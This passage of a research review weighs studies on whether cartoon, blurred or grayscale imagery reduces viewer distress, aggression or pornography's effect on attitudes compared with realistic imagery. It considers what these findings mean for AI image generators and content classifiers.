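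Making a picture with AI does not seem to make it less distressing either. In *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 28 people while they looked at emotional photographs and matching AI-generated pictures. Both activated similar areas, including the insula, which is involved in emotion. A program trained to tell from activity in the visual cortex whether someone was looking at a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph also worked for the AI-generated pictures. These results are preliminary, and similar brain activity does not prove equal distress, but they give no reason to assume that a realistic AI-generated scene is harmless to viewers.

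### Content moderators

Content moderators review images and videos that may break a platform's rules, including footage of beheadings and child abuse, and many report anxiety, depression or intrusive memories. A filter that made the work less distressing without causing more mistakes would help them. Facebook already lets its moderators blur images or turn them gray.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested grayscale and blurring on moderators doing real review work. The moderators viewed unmodified images and then modified ones, for two weeks each. Positive mood improved among the 76 who switched to grayscale but worsened among the 37 who switched to blurred images, who complained that the blur was frustrating to work with. Neither change affected negative mood, though the groups may have been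 too small to reveal a modest benefit.

Blurring may help viewers more when they can adjust it. In a 2020 experiment, mock moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider ended the task in a more positive mood than those who saw unblurred images, and worked just as quickly and accurately. Those given a fixed blur did not end in a better mood than the unblurred group, and their accuracy fell as the blur increased.

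Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) ran a stricter test in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in unmodified, blurred or gray form. Participants reported their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind.

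The task made people feel worse, and neither blurring the images nor making them gray helped. For mood and anxiety, the results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if these changes had no effect than if they had one, under standard statistical assumptions. People who saw blurred or gray images also had no fewer intrusive memories. This may be because they filled in what was missing. Those who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the details.

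In a second study, 365 people chose their own image format. About 70% chose unmodified images, often because they wanted to judge them accurately. Those who chose blur or grayscale did no better on mood, anxiety or number of intrusive memories, and they rated the memories as somewhat more distressing. That may be because more sensitive people chose the filters. Yet 68% of those who chose grayscale, and 51% of those who chose blur, said the filter reduced the images' impact.

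This gap between what people believed and how they felt weakens the case for filtering surgical images, which depends largely on people saying that a filter helped. Lewitzka and Takarangi make a similar criticism of Besançon and colleagues, whose participants could compare filtered and unfiltered versions. But the two experiments measured different things, and a filter may make a picture easier to look at for two seconds without improving someone's mood after a whole set of disturbing images. Blur and grayscale also differ from cartoon stylization. Grayscale had the weakest effect on surgical pictures, and blur hides the outlines that edge-preserving filters keep, so it may leave viewers more to imagine.

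Altering the images may also reduce accuracy less than people think. In every format, participants correctly flagged an average of at least 13.4 of the 14 images that almost everyone agreed broke the rules. However, these were easy cases, and the researchers had adjusted the blur so that people could still identify the content.

*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024) describes an online experiment and two controlled studies of six ways to make video review less upsetting for moderators. Turning the videos into cartoons significantly reduced negative emotions, and so did showing positive videos in between. If breaks with pleasant videos help about as much, platforms may not need to alter the evidence that moderators are judging.

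### When an artistic style makes pain more vivid

Artists often use style to intensify the suffering they depict. In *The visual language of pain*, Graywill and Chamberlain (2024) showed 338 people drawings of bodies that were visibly injured, in pain without a visible cause, or at rest. Half saw plain, flat drawings, and half saw artistic versions with richer textures and colors, including shapes and imagery that suggested what the pain felt like.

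When no injury was visible, the artistic versions looked more painful than the plain ones (3.96 compared with 3.27 out of 5), and people found it easier to imagine feeling the pain (3.74 compared with 3.45). When the injury was visible, style made no significant difference to either rating.

This is consistent with the surgical studies, because both sets of pictures were drawings, and the artistic ones added information about the pain. But it shows that different kinds of stylized pictures can have opposite effects. Someone could ask an image generator for a flat cartoon of a beating, or for an expressionist painting that makes the victim's agony more obvious than a photograph would. A rule that treats every non-photographic picture as milder would be wrong about the painting.

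Graywill and Chamberlain describe an earlier brain-scan study that compared photographs and cartoons of hands in painful and neutral situations. A brain area associated with pain responded more strongly to the photographs. This supports the usual view that cartoons soften viewers' response to pain, at least when the cartoon is simple and the injury is to a hand.

### Children may fear different things

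Every participant in these experiments whose age is known was an adult, but age ratings exist mainly to protect children. One surgeon whom Besançon and colleagues interviewed thought filtered pictures could be especially useful with young patients, who are more sensitive to images of surgery. Their experiment didn't test this, and children may not respond to style the way adults do.

Joanne Cantor, a communication researcher who studied what frightens children on screen, argued that younger children respond mainly to how something looks, while older children pay more attention to whether it could really happen.

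This could reverse the effect of stylization for the youngest viewers. A drawn monster with huge teeth may terrify a four-year-old, who gets little comfort from knowing that monsters do not exist. A lifelike picture of a man standing outside a school may not trouble the same child, but may frighten a ten-year-old who understands that the man could be a kidnapper. Redrawing that picture as a cartoon would not make a kidnapping any less possible, so it might not reassure the older child much.

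Cantor's account is about what children find threatening, so it does not directly predict how they would react to the same threat in two styles. A cartoonist could also make a monster less scary by giving it a friendly face. But the account suggests that classifiers should not give a grotesque picture a low rating just because it is obviously fantasy.

### Does less distress mean less harm?

Distress is itself a harm to someone who comes across a picture unwillingly, so reducing it is a benefit even if nothing else changes. There is reasonably good evidence that drawn or smoothed versions of surgical scenes cause less immediate distress. Besançon and colleagues think the same filters should work on pictures of violence and accidents, which also show blood and injuries. They may be right about the gore. But surgery is meant to help the patient, and filters that make flesh less disgusting may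 do little to reduce the horror of seeing one person torture another.

Low distress can also reflect a viewer's experience rather than the picture. In *The Perception of Aversiveness of Surgical Procedure Pictures*, nursing students found photographs of operations less unpleasant than social work students did. The nursing students most often chose the word "neutral" to describe their feelings, while the social work students mainly chose "disgust". A distress score alone is not enough to distinguish a nurse's calm, which is useful, from the calm of someone watching a beating for fun, which would be worrying.

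Distress can also protect people other than the viewer, because revulsion makes people look away and may stop them from passing a picture on. Besançon and colleagues wanted to reduce revulsion so that patients could learn about their operations, but the same filter would also reduce it for someone who enjoys images of cruelty. Graywill and Chamberlain found that people rated artistic drawings of visible injuries as more likable than plain ones (2.09 compared with 1.75 out of 5) and more beautiful, although they did not think the injuries looked any less painful. The ratings were still low, but a style that makes an injury more attractive without making it seem less painful does little to make the picture safer.

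It is less clear whether people would share stylized cruelty more. Gebhardt and colleagues review studies in which arousing content spread further, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. In one line of research, anger and disgust helped moral content spread, while sadness held it back. If stylization lowers arousal and disgust, it could make violent pictures spread less. Their own experiment is consistent with this, since people spent less time on a social media feed when it contained the milder, edited pictures. But those edits often removed things people like to look at, such as nudity and attractive faces. Removing something that repels people could make them stay longer instead.

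None of these experiments measured whether people share a cartoon of an atrocity more readily than a photograph of it. A study of this would need to record who looks away and who shares the picture. It would also need to follow viewers over time, because repeated exposure to pictures that are easy to look at might desensitize them to violence.

Who applies the style also matters. Besançon and colleagues built a browser extension called Arkangel that turns the pictures on web pages into smoother, cartoon-like versions and lets users restore the originals. Like a moderator's filter, it softens existing pictures for people who want them softened. A person who asks an image generator for a cartoon of a massacre is adding a new picture, which strangers may see. The cartoon may upset them less than a photorealistic version would, but they would have seen neither if the generator had refused.

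## Does less realistic violence cause less aggression?

Classifiers worry about what violent pictures lead people to do, as well as how upsetting they are. A child may laugh at a cartoon beating and then try it on a younger brother, so a picture that upsets nobody can still do harm. Whether drawn violence causes less aggression than lifelike violence depends on how pictures affect behavior, which psychologists have argued about for more than sixty years.

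### How a picture might make someone aggressive

One explanation is social learning, or picking up behavior by watching others, in person or on a screen. In *Learning through modeling* (1973), the psychologist Albert Bandura described studies in which people learned as much from a picture or a verbal description as from a demonstration, provided all three contained the same information about what to do, held attention equally well and suited the learner's abilities. If that is right, people should learn a chokehold about as well from a clear cartoon as from a photograph. They would learn it less well from a drawing with rubbery arms or a blurry photograph.

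Bandura also thought that watching violence could make people less reluctant to use forms of aggression they already knew. A cartoon could do this even if nobody could copy the moves in it.

The General Aggression Model, which the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman set out in 2002, describes what might happen in the viewer's mind. Ubaradka and Khanganba (2025), in *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing*, explain it as a cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

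1. A violent scene primes aggressive ideas, meaning that they come to mind more easily for a while. It may also raise arousal and hostile feelings.
2. While still in that state, the viewer has to interpret something ambiguous, such as a shove in a corridor, and is more likely to see it as hostile.
3. The viewer gets angry and is more likely to respond aggressively, often without much thought.
4. If this happens often enough, aggressive ideas come to mind easily all the time and become part of the viewer's personality.

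These steps lead to different predictions about cartoons. A drawn knife is still recognizable, so it should prime aggressive ideas about as well as a photographed one. Arousal should be lower, since stylized pictures usually arouse people less. Long-term learning should depend on whether viewers take the scene as a guide to how people behave, which a change of style may not affect. Because the model does not specify how much each step contributes, nobody can use it to calculate how much aggression a cartoon style would prevent.

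Since the early 1970s, many researchers who worry about media violence have argued that the more real violence seems, the more aggressive its viewers are likely to become. Some critics complain that, under the model, the brain can't tell fiction from reality, but if the brain worked that way, style would hardly matter.

### A costumed cat and a plastic doll

In 1963 Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross published an experiment with 96 nursery school children that tested whether less realistic violence causes less aggression. Some children watched an adult attack a plastic doll in front of them. Others watched a film of an adult doing the same thing, and a third group watched a cartoon cat do it on a television screen. A control group saw no attack. The researchers had matched the children for how aggressive they usually were, and afterwards recorded how aggressively each child played.

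Children who had seen the cat had the highest average score for total aggression, 99. The average was 92 for those who had seen the film of a human, 83 for those who had seen the live attack, and 54 for the control group. Yet the children were less inclined to imitate the cat than the live adult.

These results are compatible because imitation and total aggression are different measures. Imitation meant copying the attacker's unusual blows and hostile remarks, which children in the control group rarely produced. Total aggression also included aggressive acts the children already knew. A child might forget exactly how the cat hit the doll, or might not see a cat as someone to copy, and still conclude that hitting was acceptable. Bandura later called the cat "a somewhat weaker teacher but an equally effective disinhibitor". He considered the three kinds of attack equally disinhibiting, so the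 cat's higher score is not good evidence that cartoons are worse.

The cat in the experiment was an adult in a costume, filmed just as the human attacker was, although the experiment is often cited as evidence about cartoons. The costume made the attacker less like a real person but didn't turn the picture into a drawing, so the researchers tested fantasy more than the stylization that image generators produce. Their result is more relevant to the superhero films that ratings boards treat leniently than to a watercolor of a stabbing.

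The experiment also provides little evidence about serious violence, because hitting a plastic doll hurts nobody and the children may have thought the adults expected it. But it counts against the view that children ignore an attack once they can see that the attacker is make-believe.

### What cartoons leave out

Many cartoons leave out the victim's pain, and research that Handsley and Warburton cite suggests that viewers learn aggression more readily from violence that seems painless. If a cartoonist showed the victim crying or going to hospital, the cartoon would probably be more upsetting and less likely to encourage imitation, even though its style was the same. A single generated picture has no later scene, so any sign of pain has to be in the picture itself.

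Some evidence links violent television to longer-term effects in children, but it does not separate drawn violence from filmed violence. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) compared parents' reports of what their preschoolers watched with the children's own reports of their behavior 11 years later. Boys who had seen violent content were more likely to report physical aggression, such as hitting someone to take something. The children came from a fairly low-risk, middle-class population, which makes poverty a less likely explanation, but parents who let a three-year-old watch violent programs may differ from other parents in many ways.

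### Do better graphics make violent games worse?

Games are useful for studying realism because a programmer can change how an attack looks without changing what the player does. Early researchers did not do this. *Behavioural realism and the activation of aggressive concepts in violent video games* (Zendle, Kudenko and Cairns, 2018) describes two experiments that compared older games with more realistic newer ones.

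Ivory and Kalyanaraman had people play either *Zombie Raid*, from 1995, or the later and more realistic *The House of the Dead 2*. They found no significant difference in aggressive thoughts or feelings. Krcmar and colleagues compared *Doom* with the more realistic *Doom 3*. People who played *Doom 3* expressed stronger intentions to be physically aggressive, but they did not retaliate more when given the chance.

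The *Doom* result is some evidence that realism matters, but the two games differ in much more than their graphics. If *Doom 3* was harder or more frustrating, that could have made its players more aggressive.

A better method is to build one game and change one feature. Zendle, Cairns and Kudenko did this in *Higher Graphical Fidelity Decreases Players' Access to Aggressive Concepts* (2015), using a driving game in which players had two minutes to run over as many pedestrians as possible. Half of the 710 players got detailed, realistic graphics, and the others got simple, abstract ones. Some players also read a short violent story beforehand, which made no significant difference.

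After the game, players had three minutes to fill in the missing letters in as many of 98 words as they could. Some could become either violent or harmless words, such as "ki__", which could become "kill" or "kiss". The score was the share of completed words with an aggressive meaning. Psychologists use this score as a sign of how readily aggressive ideas come to mind, which corresponds to the first step of the General Aggression Model.

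Realistic graphics lowered the score, although the researchers expected them to raise it. Players of the realistic version gave aggressive answers 22.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for players of the abstract version. If graphics had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The difference was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and graphics explained only 0.8% of the variation in players' scores.

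Players of the realistic version killed slightly more pedestrians, 26 on average compared with 23, and players who killed more tended to give more aggressive answers. Differences in how people played therefore cannot explain the result, as they might have if guilt had led players of the realistic version to avoid the pedestrians.

Zendle and colleagues tentatively explain this with the cartoonist Scott McCloud's theory that a simple drawing in a comic makes readers think about the idea it stands for, while a detailed one draws attention to the particular thing shown. A few blocks colliding with a car might make players think "killing", while a realistic street gives them scenery to look at. Something similar may have happened with the blurred images in the content moderation experiment, where viewers said they worked hard to imagine the missing details.

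Players may also have tried to influence the result. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) ran two experiments with almost 2,000 participants. They told some that researchers wanted to show that violent games increase aggression, and others that researchers wanted to show no effect. Habitual players of violent games appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers wanted to blame games. Zendle and colleagues recruited people from gaming websites. If the realistic version looked more like the games critics complain about, its players may have been more suspicious and avoided writing "kill". This would make abstract graphics look worse than they are, but nobody has shown that it happened.

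### Bodies that fall and soldiers that think

A game can also seem realistic when things in it behave as they would in life. Zendle and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of realism with a shooting game in which players fought off waves of soldiers. With 898 players, they varied only how the soldiers died. In one version the bodies crumpled according to where the bullet hit, and in the other they fell the same way every time. With another 1,880 players, they varied the soldiers' tactics. The more realistic soldiers took cover, crept around to the player's side and fired to distract the player while others advanced. The less realistic ones mostly walked forward shooting or stood at a distance.

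| Feature made more realistic | Players | Aggressive answers, less realistic version | Aggressive answers, more realistic version | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics (2015) | 710 | 24.2% | 22.0% | 1.4% |
| How bodies fall (2018) | 898 | 24% | 24% | 58% |
| Soldiers' tactics (2018) | 1,880 | 22.8% | 21.6% | 5.3% |

None of the three changes made players give more aggressive answers. The experiment on tactics is harder to interpret because clever soldiers are more difficult to fight, and players who feel incompetent may become more aggressive. The researchers measured players' sense of competence and found that it explained very little of the difference.

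These unusually large experiments make it unlikely that realism strongly increases aggressive thoughts, at least in short games played by adults. The only clear difference was small and unexpected, and the researchers wanted to see whether it would recur in a laboratory, so the experiments do not show that cartoons are more dangerous than photographs. Most of the players in the graphics experiment were young men. The driving game had no nonviolent version, so it is possible that neither of the versions tested increased violent thoughts.

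The measure also has problems. There is no standard way to choose the incomplete words, and the people who devised this test did not explain how they chose theirs. More importantly, completing "ki__" as "kill" doesn't show that someone wants to hurt anyone. A crossword about murder would probably make people think of violent words without making them dangerous.

Games may not even prime the ideas they depict. For *No priming in video games* (2018), Zendle, Cairns and Kudenko made two versions of a maze game. In one, the player was a car looking for its garage and avoiding trucks, and in the other a mouse looking for its hole and avoiding cats. Afterwards, players sorted pictures into categories as fast as they could. Priming should have made people who had played as the car faster at recognizing vehicles, but players were slower to sort pictures of the things in their own game. A second experiment,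 with 460 people playing a different vehicle game, gave the same result.

Psychologists usually see this kind of slowing when people have been ignoring something. Players may ignore what a game depicts because they are concentrating on winning. A player trying to avoid an obstacle may pay little attention to whether it looks like a truck or a cat. If so, realism would have less effect in a game than in a picture that someone stops to look at. AI-generated images are more like such pictures, so results from games may understate how much an image's style matters.

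The same article describes an experiment by Kneer and colleagues that changed the violence itself. In the cartoonish game *Team Fortress 2*, some players burned their opponents to death with flamethrowers, while others fired rainbows that made opponents fall down laughing. The type of weapon had no significant effect on aggressive thoughts, but the game's difficulty did. If even replacing burning with laughter had no significant effect, showing a drawn flame instead of a photographic one is unlikely to make much difference.

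### More blood is not the same as better graphics

Studies of blood have had different results. Zendle and colleagues cite earlier research in which gore in a violent game made aggressive ideas come to mind more easily. Handsley and Warburton, who reviewed research for Australian classifiers, included studies in which blood increased hostility. The driving game in the 2015 experiment contained no blood because the researchers wanted to keep it mild.

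The finding that gore makes players think more aggressively is compatible with the finding that realistic graphics do not, because gore is graphic detail, and a game can have a lot of it in any style. The two are confused because newer games tend to have more elaborate wounds as well as better lighting and more convincing faces. Comparing an old game with a new one therefore cannot show whether gore or realism matters.

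This suggests that an image generator may reduce aggression more by removing blood from a picture than by redrawing it as a cartoon. But a bloodless attack may also look painless, which is a separate problem. The picture least likely to cause aggression might make the victim's suffering obvious without dwelling on the wound, for example by showing frightened relatives at a bedside. No experiment described here compares such a picture with a bloodless, painless cartoon fight.

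### Getting used to violence

Violent pictures could also change people gradually by desensitizing them, so that they react less strongly to violence and are slower to help a victim or more willing to attack someone. Researchers look for desensitization by measuring heart rate, sweating, and a brain signal called the P300, which is usually larger when a picture matters to the viewer.

In one experiment that Ubaradka and Khanganba describe, people who had played a violent game with computer graphics for 20 minutes showed a weaker physical response to footage of real fights. If the finding is right, getting used to artificial violence can dull people's response to real violence, and a lack of realism gives only limited protection.

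Therapists treating a fear of spiders may start with pictures, because getting used to a mild version can make the real one easier to face. Similarly, a mild cartoon could help somebody get used to cruelty. But it might do so more slowly than a photograph, because it provokes a weaker reaction to begin with. Which effect is stronger would depend partly on how many more cartoons people are willing to look at.

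But the evidence for desensitization is inconsistent. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review, cites studies that compared violent and nonviolent versions of the same game and found no significant difference in sweating or heart rate. It also describes a brain-imaging study in which men who did not usually play violent games showed no loss of empathy after playing them. As with aggressive thoughts, the effect seems harder to find when researchers control the comparison more carefully.

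Ubaradka and Khanganba also object that many experiments expose people to violence for only a few minutes, while desensitization is supposed to build up over months or years. Someone may react less to the tenth violent picture in an hour but be as shocked as ever the next day.

Their own study looked at habits instead. They recruited 27 students who had played violent games for at least two hours a day over the past year, and 27 who had spent as long watching violent films and programs but did not play games. People normally recognize happy faces more accurately than angry or frightened ones, and the General Aggression Model suggests that violent media should weaken this advantage. They found no such weakening. But the study was small and both groups consumed a lot of violent media, so it cannot rule out a modest difference from people who avoid it altogether.

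### How much aggression is there to prevent?

Stylization can prevent only the aggression that a realistic picture would have caused. If realistic violence causes almost no aggression, a cartoon version cannot cause much less.

Researchers disagree about how much violent games affect aggression. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually express the effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation is about 0.2 in the meta-analyses that support a link and between 0.04 and 0.06 in those by skeptics. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in people's aggression that violent games would account for. That share is about 4% using the higher estimate and less than 0.4% using the skeptics' estimates.

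Part of the disagreement is about publication bias. Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find an effect, which would make the average published effect too large. In 2017 Hilgard and colleagues reanalyzed the studies behind one of the best-known meta-analyses and found signs of this bias, including among studies the original researchers had considered the best. Correcting for it made the estimated effects smaller, but the correlation in surveys of players stayed at about 0.21, so publication bias does not explain all of the findings.

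*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019) argues that violent games increase aggression. It cites surveys in which people who play more violent games are more aggressive, studies that follow players over time and adjust for how aggressive they were at the start, and experiments that assign people to violent or nonviolent games. It argues that some studies will miss the effect because it is typically not large. An American Psychological Association task force that examined research from 2009 to 2013 also concluded that violent games increase aggressive behavior, but it found too little evidence to link them to crime.

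Some of the strongest evidence against a meaningful effect comes from *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019). Earlier researchers often had a lot of freedom in how to analyze their results. For example, one common laboratory test of aggression had been scored in more than 155 ways across more than 125 papers. To avoid this, Przybylski and Weinstein committed to an analysis plan before collecting data.

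The researchers surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a parent or carer of each. The teenagers listed the games they had played most in the past month and said how long they played them. The carers described the teenagers' behavior, such as fighting and bullying. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether each game had PEGI's violence label. After the researchers adjusted for gender and how aggressive the teenagers said they were, the correlation between violent play and aggressive behavior was 0.01. The plausible range was −0.08 to 0.10, well below the 0.2 they had expected from earlier studies.

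The adjustment may have been too strict. If violent games had already made a teenager more aggressive, the teenager's own answers would reflect that, and adjusting for them would hide part of the effect. Without adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, still much lower than 0.2. Like other one-time surveys, the study also could not show whether games caused aggression or aggressive teenagers chose violent games.

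In one check, they repeated the analysis but gave violent games more weight if PEGI had rated them 16, and more still if it had rated them 18. Since PEGI gives a 16 to violence that looks like real life, this version counted lifelike violence more heavily than cartoonish violence. They found no link with aggression this time either. The weighting also reflected brutality, so this is only a rough test of realism, but the result is what one would expect if realistic games were no worse than stylized ones.

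The dispute continues. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel surveyed Czech adolescents every six months for two years, starting at age 11, to test whether a child became more aggressive or less empathetic after playing more violent games than usual. They found little support for the General Aggression Model. Teng and Bushman reanalyzed the data and argued that this conclusion was unjustified. Among other things, they objected that the study scored each child by the single most violent game the child played, and suggested that long-term effects might have occurred before the study began. *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2026) defends the original study.

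Lacko and colleagues reran their analysis with the average, the total and a score that took playing time into account. Some results changed, but none of the alternatives consistently supported the model. They also found apparent errors in the averages that Teng and Bushman had used. One child's games had violence scores of 2, 4 and 3, but the reanalysis listed the average as 4 instead of 3.

Lacko and colleagues also complain more broadly that defenders of the model can explain almost any result. They can treat a rise in aggression as confirmation and, if there is no rise, say the damage happened earlier. Lacko and colleagues have an obvious interest in defending their own study, but this objection is fair, and it applies to stylization too. Someone who believes that realism increases aggression should be able to predict how much less aggressive people will be after watching the cartoon version.

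The smaller the effect of violent games, the more people an experiment needs to detect whether stylization reduces it. Suppose stylization halves the effect. If the full effect is a correlation of 0.2, a rough calculation suggests that an experiment comparing realistic and stylized versions would need somewhat fewer than 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the full effect is 0.06, it would need about 8,700.

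The experiments by Zendle and colleagues were therefore large enough, or nearly so, to detect a substantial benefit from less realistic violence if the higher estimates are right and apply to aggressive thoughts. They found no benefit. If the lower estimates are right, there could be a small benefit that none of these experiments was likely to detect. It would be too small to matter much for any one viewer, but it might matter for a picture that many millions of people see.

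### When researchers count cartoon violence as no violence

*Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* shows how sorting games by age rating can mislead. Olejarnik and Romano asked 166 players for their three favorite games, counted games rated below 16 by PEGI as nonviolent, and measured the players' aggression with a questionnaire.

People who preferred games rated 16 or 18 reported more hostility and verbal aggression, but not significantly more anger or physical aggression. The comparison group combined people who like cartoon combat with people who like puzzles, so these results don't show whether realistic violence is worse than cartoon violence.

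Suppose half of the "nonviolent" group actually plays stylized violent games, and both kinds of violence raise scores on an aggression questionnaire by 4 points. The realistic group's average will rise by 4 points and the "nonviolent" group's by 2, so the researchers will see a gap of 2. They would see the same gap if realistic violence raised scores by 2 points and stylized violence had no effect. They therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether stylization offers complete protection or none.

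How researchers define a violent game can also change the result. Olejarnik and Romano note that an earlier Italian study using the same questionnaires counted only games rated 18 as violent and found no link with aggression. The difference might be due to the players, though, because some of Olejarnik and Romano's came from online communities about narcissism, which is itself associated with aggression.

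Przybylski and Weinstein avoided much of this problem by counting any game with PEGI's violence label as violent, however unrealistic the violence. When they repeated the analysis with American ratings, their list of violent content included the "fantasy violence" label but not "cartoon violence", so a game with only the latter would apparently have counted as nonviolent.

A fair test would randomly assign people to a realistic violent, stylized violent or nonviolent version of the same material. *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games* (2019) shows that this kind of controlled comparison is possible with children. In the study, 220 children played one of three versions of a game: with guns, with swords or without violence. They rated both armed versions as more violent, but all three as about equally exciting and fun. A similar trial could keep the guns and change only how the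 shooting looks.

Such a trial would still test only fictional violence. Holman and colleagues point out that most experiments on violent images use fictional scenes from games, and that we can learn little from them about how people respond to real scenes. A cartoon of a real massacre may lead viewers to admire the killer or blame a real group of people, and they could act on either feeling even if they know the image is a drawing.

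## Does stylization change the effects of sexual imagery of invented adults?

A sexual picture of an invented adult cannot humiliate the person it shows, so any harm it does must come through its viewers. Arousal alone is not a harm, since it is usually why an adult asked for the picture. The worry is that viewers will form false or cruel expectations of sex and act on them with their partners.

Stylization might reduce this risk if drawings seem less true to life and viewers therefore learn less about sex from them, or if drawings arouse viewers less and so make less of an impression. The studies described here test related ideas, but with photographs and questionnaires instead of drawings.

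### Learning from pornography that seems true to life

A teenager with little sexual experience may treat pornography as a guide to what other people do and enjoy. If so, pornography should shape attitudes more when viewers think it reflects real life.

Baams, Overbeek and colleagues (2015), in *Perceived Realism Moderates the Relation Between Sexualized Media Consumption and Permissive Sexual Attitudes*, surveyed 444 Dutch students three times over a year, starting when they were 13 to 16. The students reported how often they used sexual magazines, films and websites, and how much they approved of such things as sex with somebody they had just met. They also rated statements such as "The sex you see in porn is like in real life." The researchers then split the students into two groups at the median score for perceived realism.

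In the group that found pornography more realistic, students whose use increased faster also tended to become permissive faster. The standardized association between the two rates of change was 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.56. In the other group it was 0.18, with a range of −0.11 to 0.52, so there may have been no association.

Baams and colleagues conclude that changes in pornography use and permissiveness go together only among students who find pornography realistic. But the two groups' ranges overlap a lot, and a rough calculation puts the difference between the groups at 0.19, give or take 0.37, which is compatible with no difference. A model that let the groups differ fit the data better, but it let several associations differ at once, so the better fit doesn't show that this one did. At the start of the study, use and permissiveness were almost as closely linked among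 students who found pornography unrealistic (0.56) as among the rest (0.60).

Peter and Valkenburg (2010), in *Processes underlying the effects of adolescents' use of sexually explicit Internet material*, surveyed 959 Dutch adolescents, also three times, but gave perceived realism a different role. According to Baams and colleagues, adolescents who saw more explicit material later took a more physical and casual view of sex, and perceived realism accounted for at least part of the link. Watching pornography seemed to make it look more lifelike, which in turn changed attitudes. Baams and colleagues also cite a Danish study of young adults in which perceived realism made no difference to the link between pornography and sexist attitudes.

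Surveys cannot establish that pornography changed anyone's attitudes, even when they follow the same people over time. Adolescents who already approve of casual sex may look for pornography that fits their views, and Peter and Valkenburg found that attitudes predicted later viewing as well as viewing predicting later attitudes. Approval of casual sex and pornography use could also both increase with age. The effect of perceived realism is similarly hard to isolate, because the Dutch boys who found pornography more realistic also tended to use more of it. They may have differed from other boys in experience, friends or curiosity, any of which could explain why their attitudes changed differently. Researchers cannot ethically test these explanations by randomly assigning 14-year-olds to watch pornography.

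Approving of casual sex is also very different from being willing to force somebody to have sex. Baams and colleagues asked about casual sex, cheating and showing nudity online, so we can infer little about sexual aggression from their results.

These findings are even harder to apply to stylization because each student gave an opinion of pornography in general, not of particular pictures. An exaggerated cartoon body might make a viewer doubt that real people look like that, but not that they behave as the cartoon shows.

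Reminding viewers that pornography is artificial may not help much either. In *Der Einfluss von Pornografiekompetenz auf Explizite und Implizite Einstellungen*, Thomas and Buijzen showed mainstream pornography to 80 adults and tested a three-minute video about how much effort goes into constructing it. Compared with a control video, the lesson did not change how realistic they thought pornography was. A study this small could miss a modest effect, and a cartoon makes the artifice more obvious than a short lesson does. Still, people can know that a scene is staged and believe that it shows what sex is like.

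### Does a fake person arouse viewers less?

Arousal could affect attitudes too. Baams and colleagues discuss a theory that sexual media bring existing attitudes to mind and that arousal then strengthens those attitudes. If that theory is right, a less arousing picture might have less influence.

Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024), in *Real is the new sexy*, tested whether people find a sexual picture less arousing if they think AI made it. They asked 57 heterosexual adults to rate 60 pictures of models in underwear or swimwear, once for how arousing each picture was and once for how likely it was to be real. They told participants that some pictures were AI-generated, but all were photographs.

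Pictures that seemed more real were also more arousing. On a scale from 1 to 6, men's estimated arousal was 2.69 for pictures one standard deviation below average in realness and 3.28 for those one standard deviation above. For women, the figures were 2.01 and 2.56. But arousal might make a picture seem more real, so this result does not show that realness increased arousal.

A second study therefore told 108 other people that 30 photographs were the work of professional photographers and that another 30 were AI-generated images of people who don't exist. It varied which pictures got which description. Participants found the supposedly real models about 9% more arousing, a difference of roughly 0.2 points (Cohen's $d$ = 0.43).

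One table in the article shows higher average arousal ratings for the pictures presented as AI-generated. The abstract and discussion both report that the "real" pictures were more arousing, so the table's labels are probably swapped, but the error makes the result less certain. Participants also knew which pictures they were supposed to think were fake, and may have rated them lower because that seemed the sensible answer. Marini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people reported stronger feelings about video clips presented as documentary than about clips presented as fiction, but showed no significant difference in physiological arousal.

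Marini and colleagues changed what people believed about the pictures and kept the pictures the same, so this research does not show that drawings are less arousing than photorealistic AI images. Stylization changes the picture and often leaves beliefs as they were. Anyone who asks an image generator for a nude knows that nobody posed for it, so the belief that lowered arousal in the experiment would be present whichever style the user chose. A stranger who later comes across a photorealistic nude may take it for a photograph. For that viewer, a cartoon style could lower arousal by making it obvious that the person is invented.

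Marini and colleagues suggest that real people are more arousing because a viewer could in principle become intimate with them, and because an artificial person may seem eerie. If eeriness is the main reason, a drawing could be more arousing than a nearly perfect fake, because it isn't meant to pass for a real person. The study used only pictures of people in underwear and did not examine same-sex attraction, so the effect might differ for explicit images or other viewers.

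### What performers' limits have to do with style

Studies of pornography often treat it as a single category. *Adolescents and Pornography*, a review of 20 years of research, defines it as professional or user-made pictures or videos intended to arouse the viewer, which could include drawings. Baams and colleagues used a Dutch questionnaire with questions about magazines, videos and websites, but none about whether the people in them were drawn. Someone who watched only animated pornography could therefore get the same score as someone who watched only filmed pornography.

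Drawn pornography may differ from filmed pornography in content as well as style. Unlike filmmakers, artists and image generators don't need performers who agree to the acts and can survive them, so drawn pornography can include torture that nobody could safely perform. If its users turned out to have more violent attitudes than other people, the cause might be the content, or a prior taste for violence that led them to it, rather than the drawn style.

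None of the studies described here showed people the same sexual scene as a drawing and as a photograph, so none measured the effect of style directly. Researchers could measure it by generating one scene in both styles, telling adult volunteers that AI made both versions, and asking them afterwards what they think most people want from sex. The researchers would need to keep the characters' expressions the same, because a victim who appears to enjoy an assault conveys something very different from one who is terrified.

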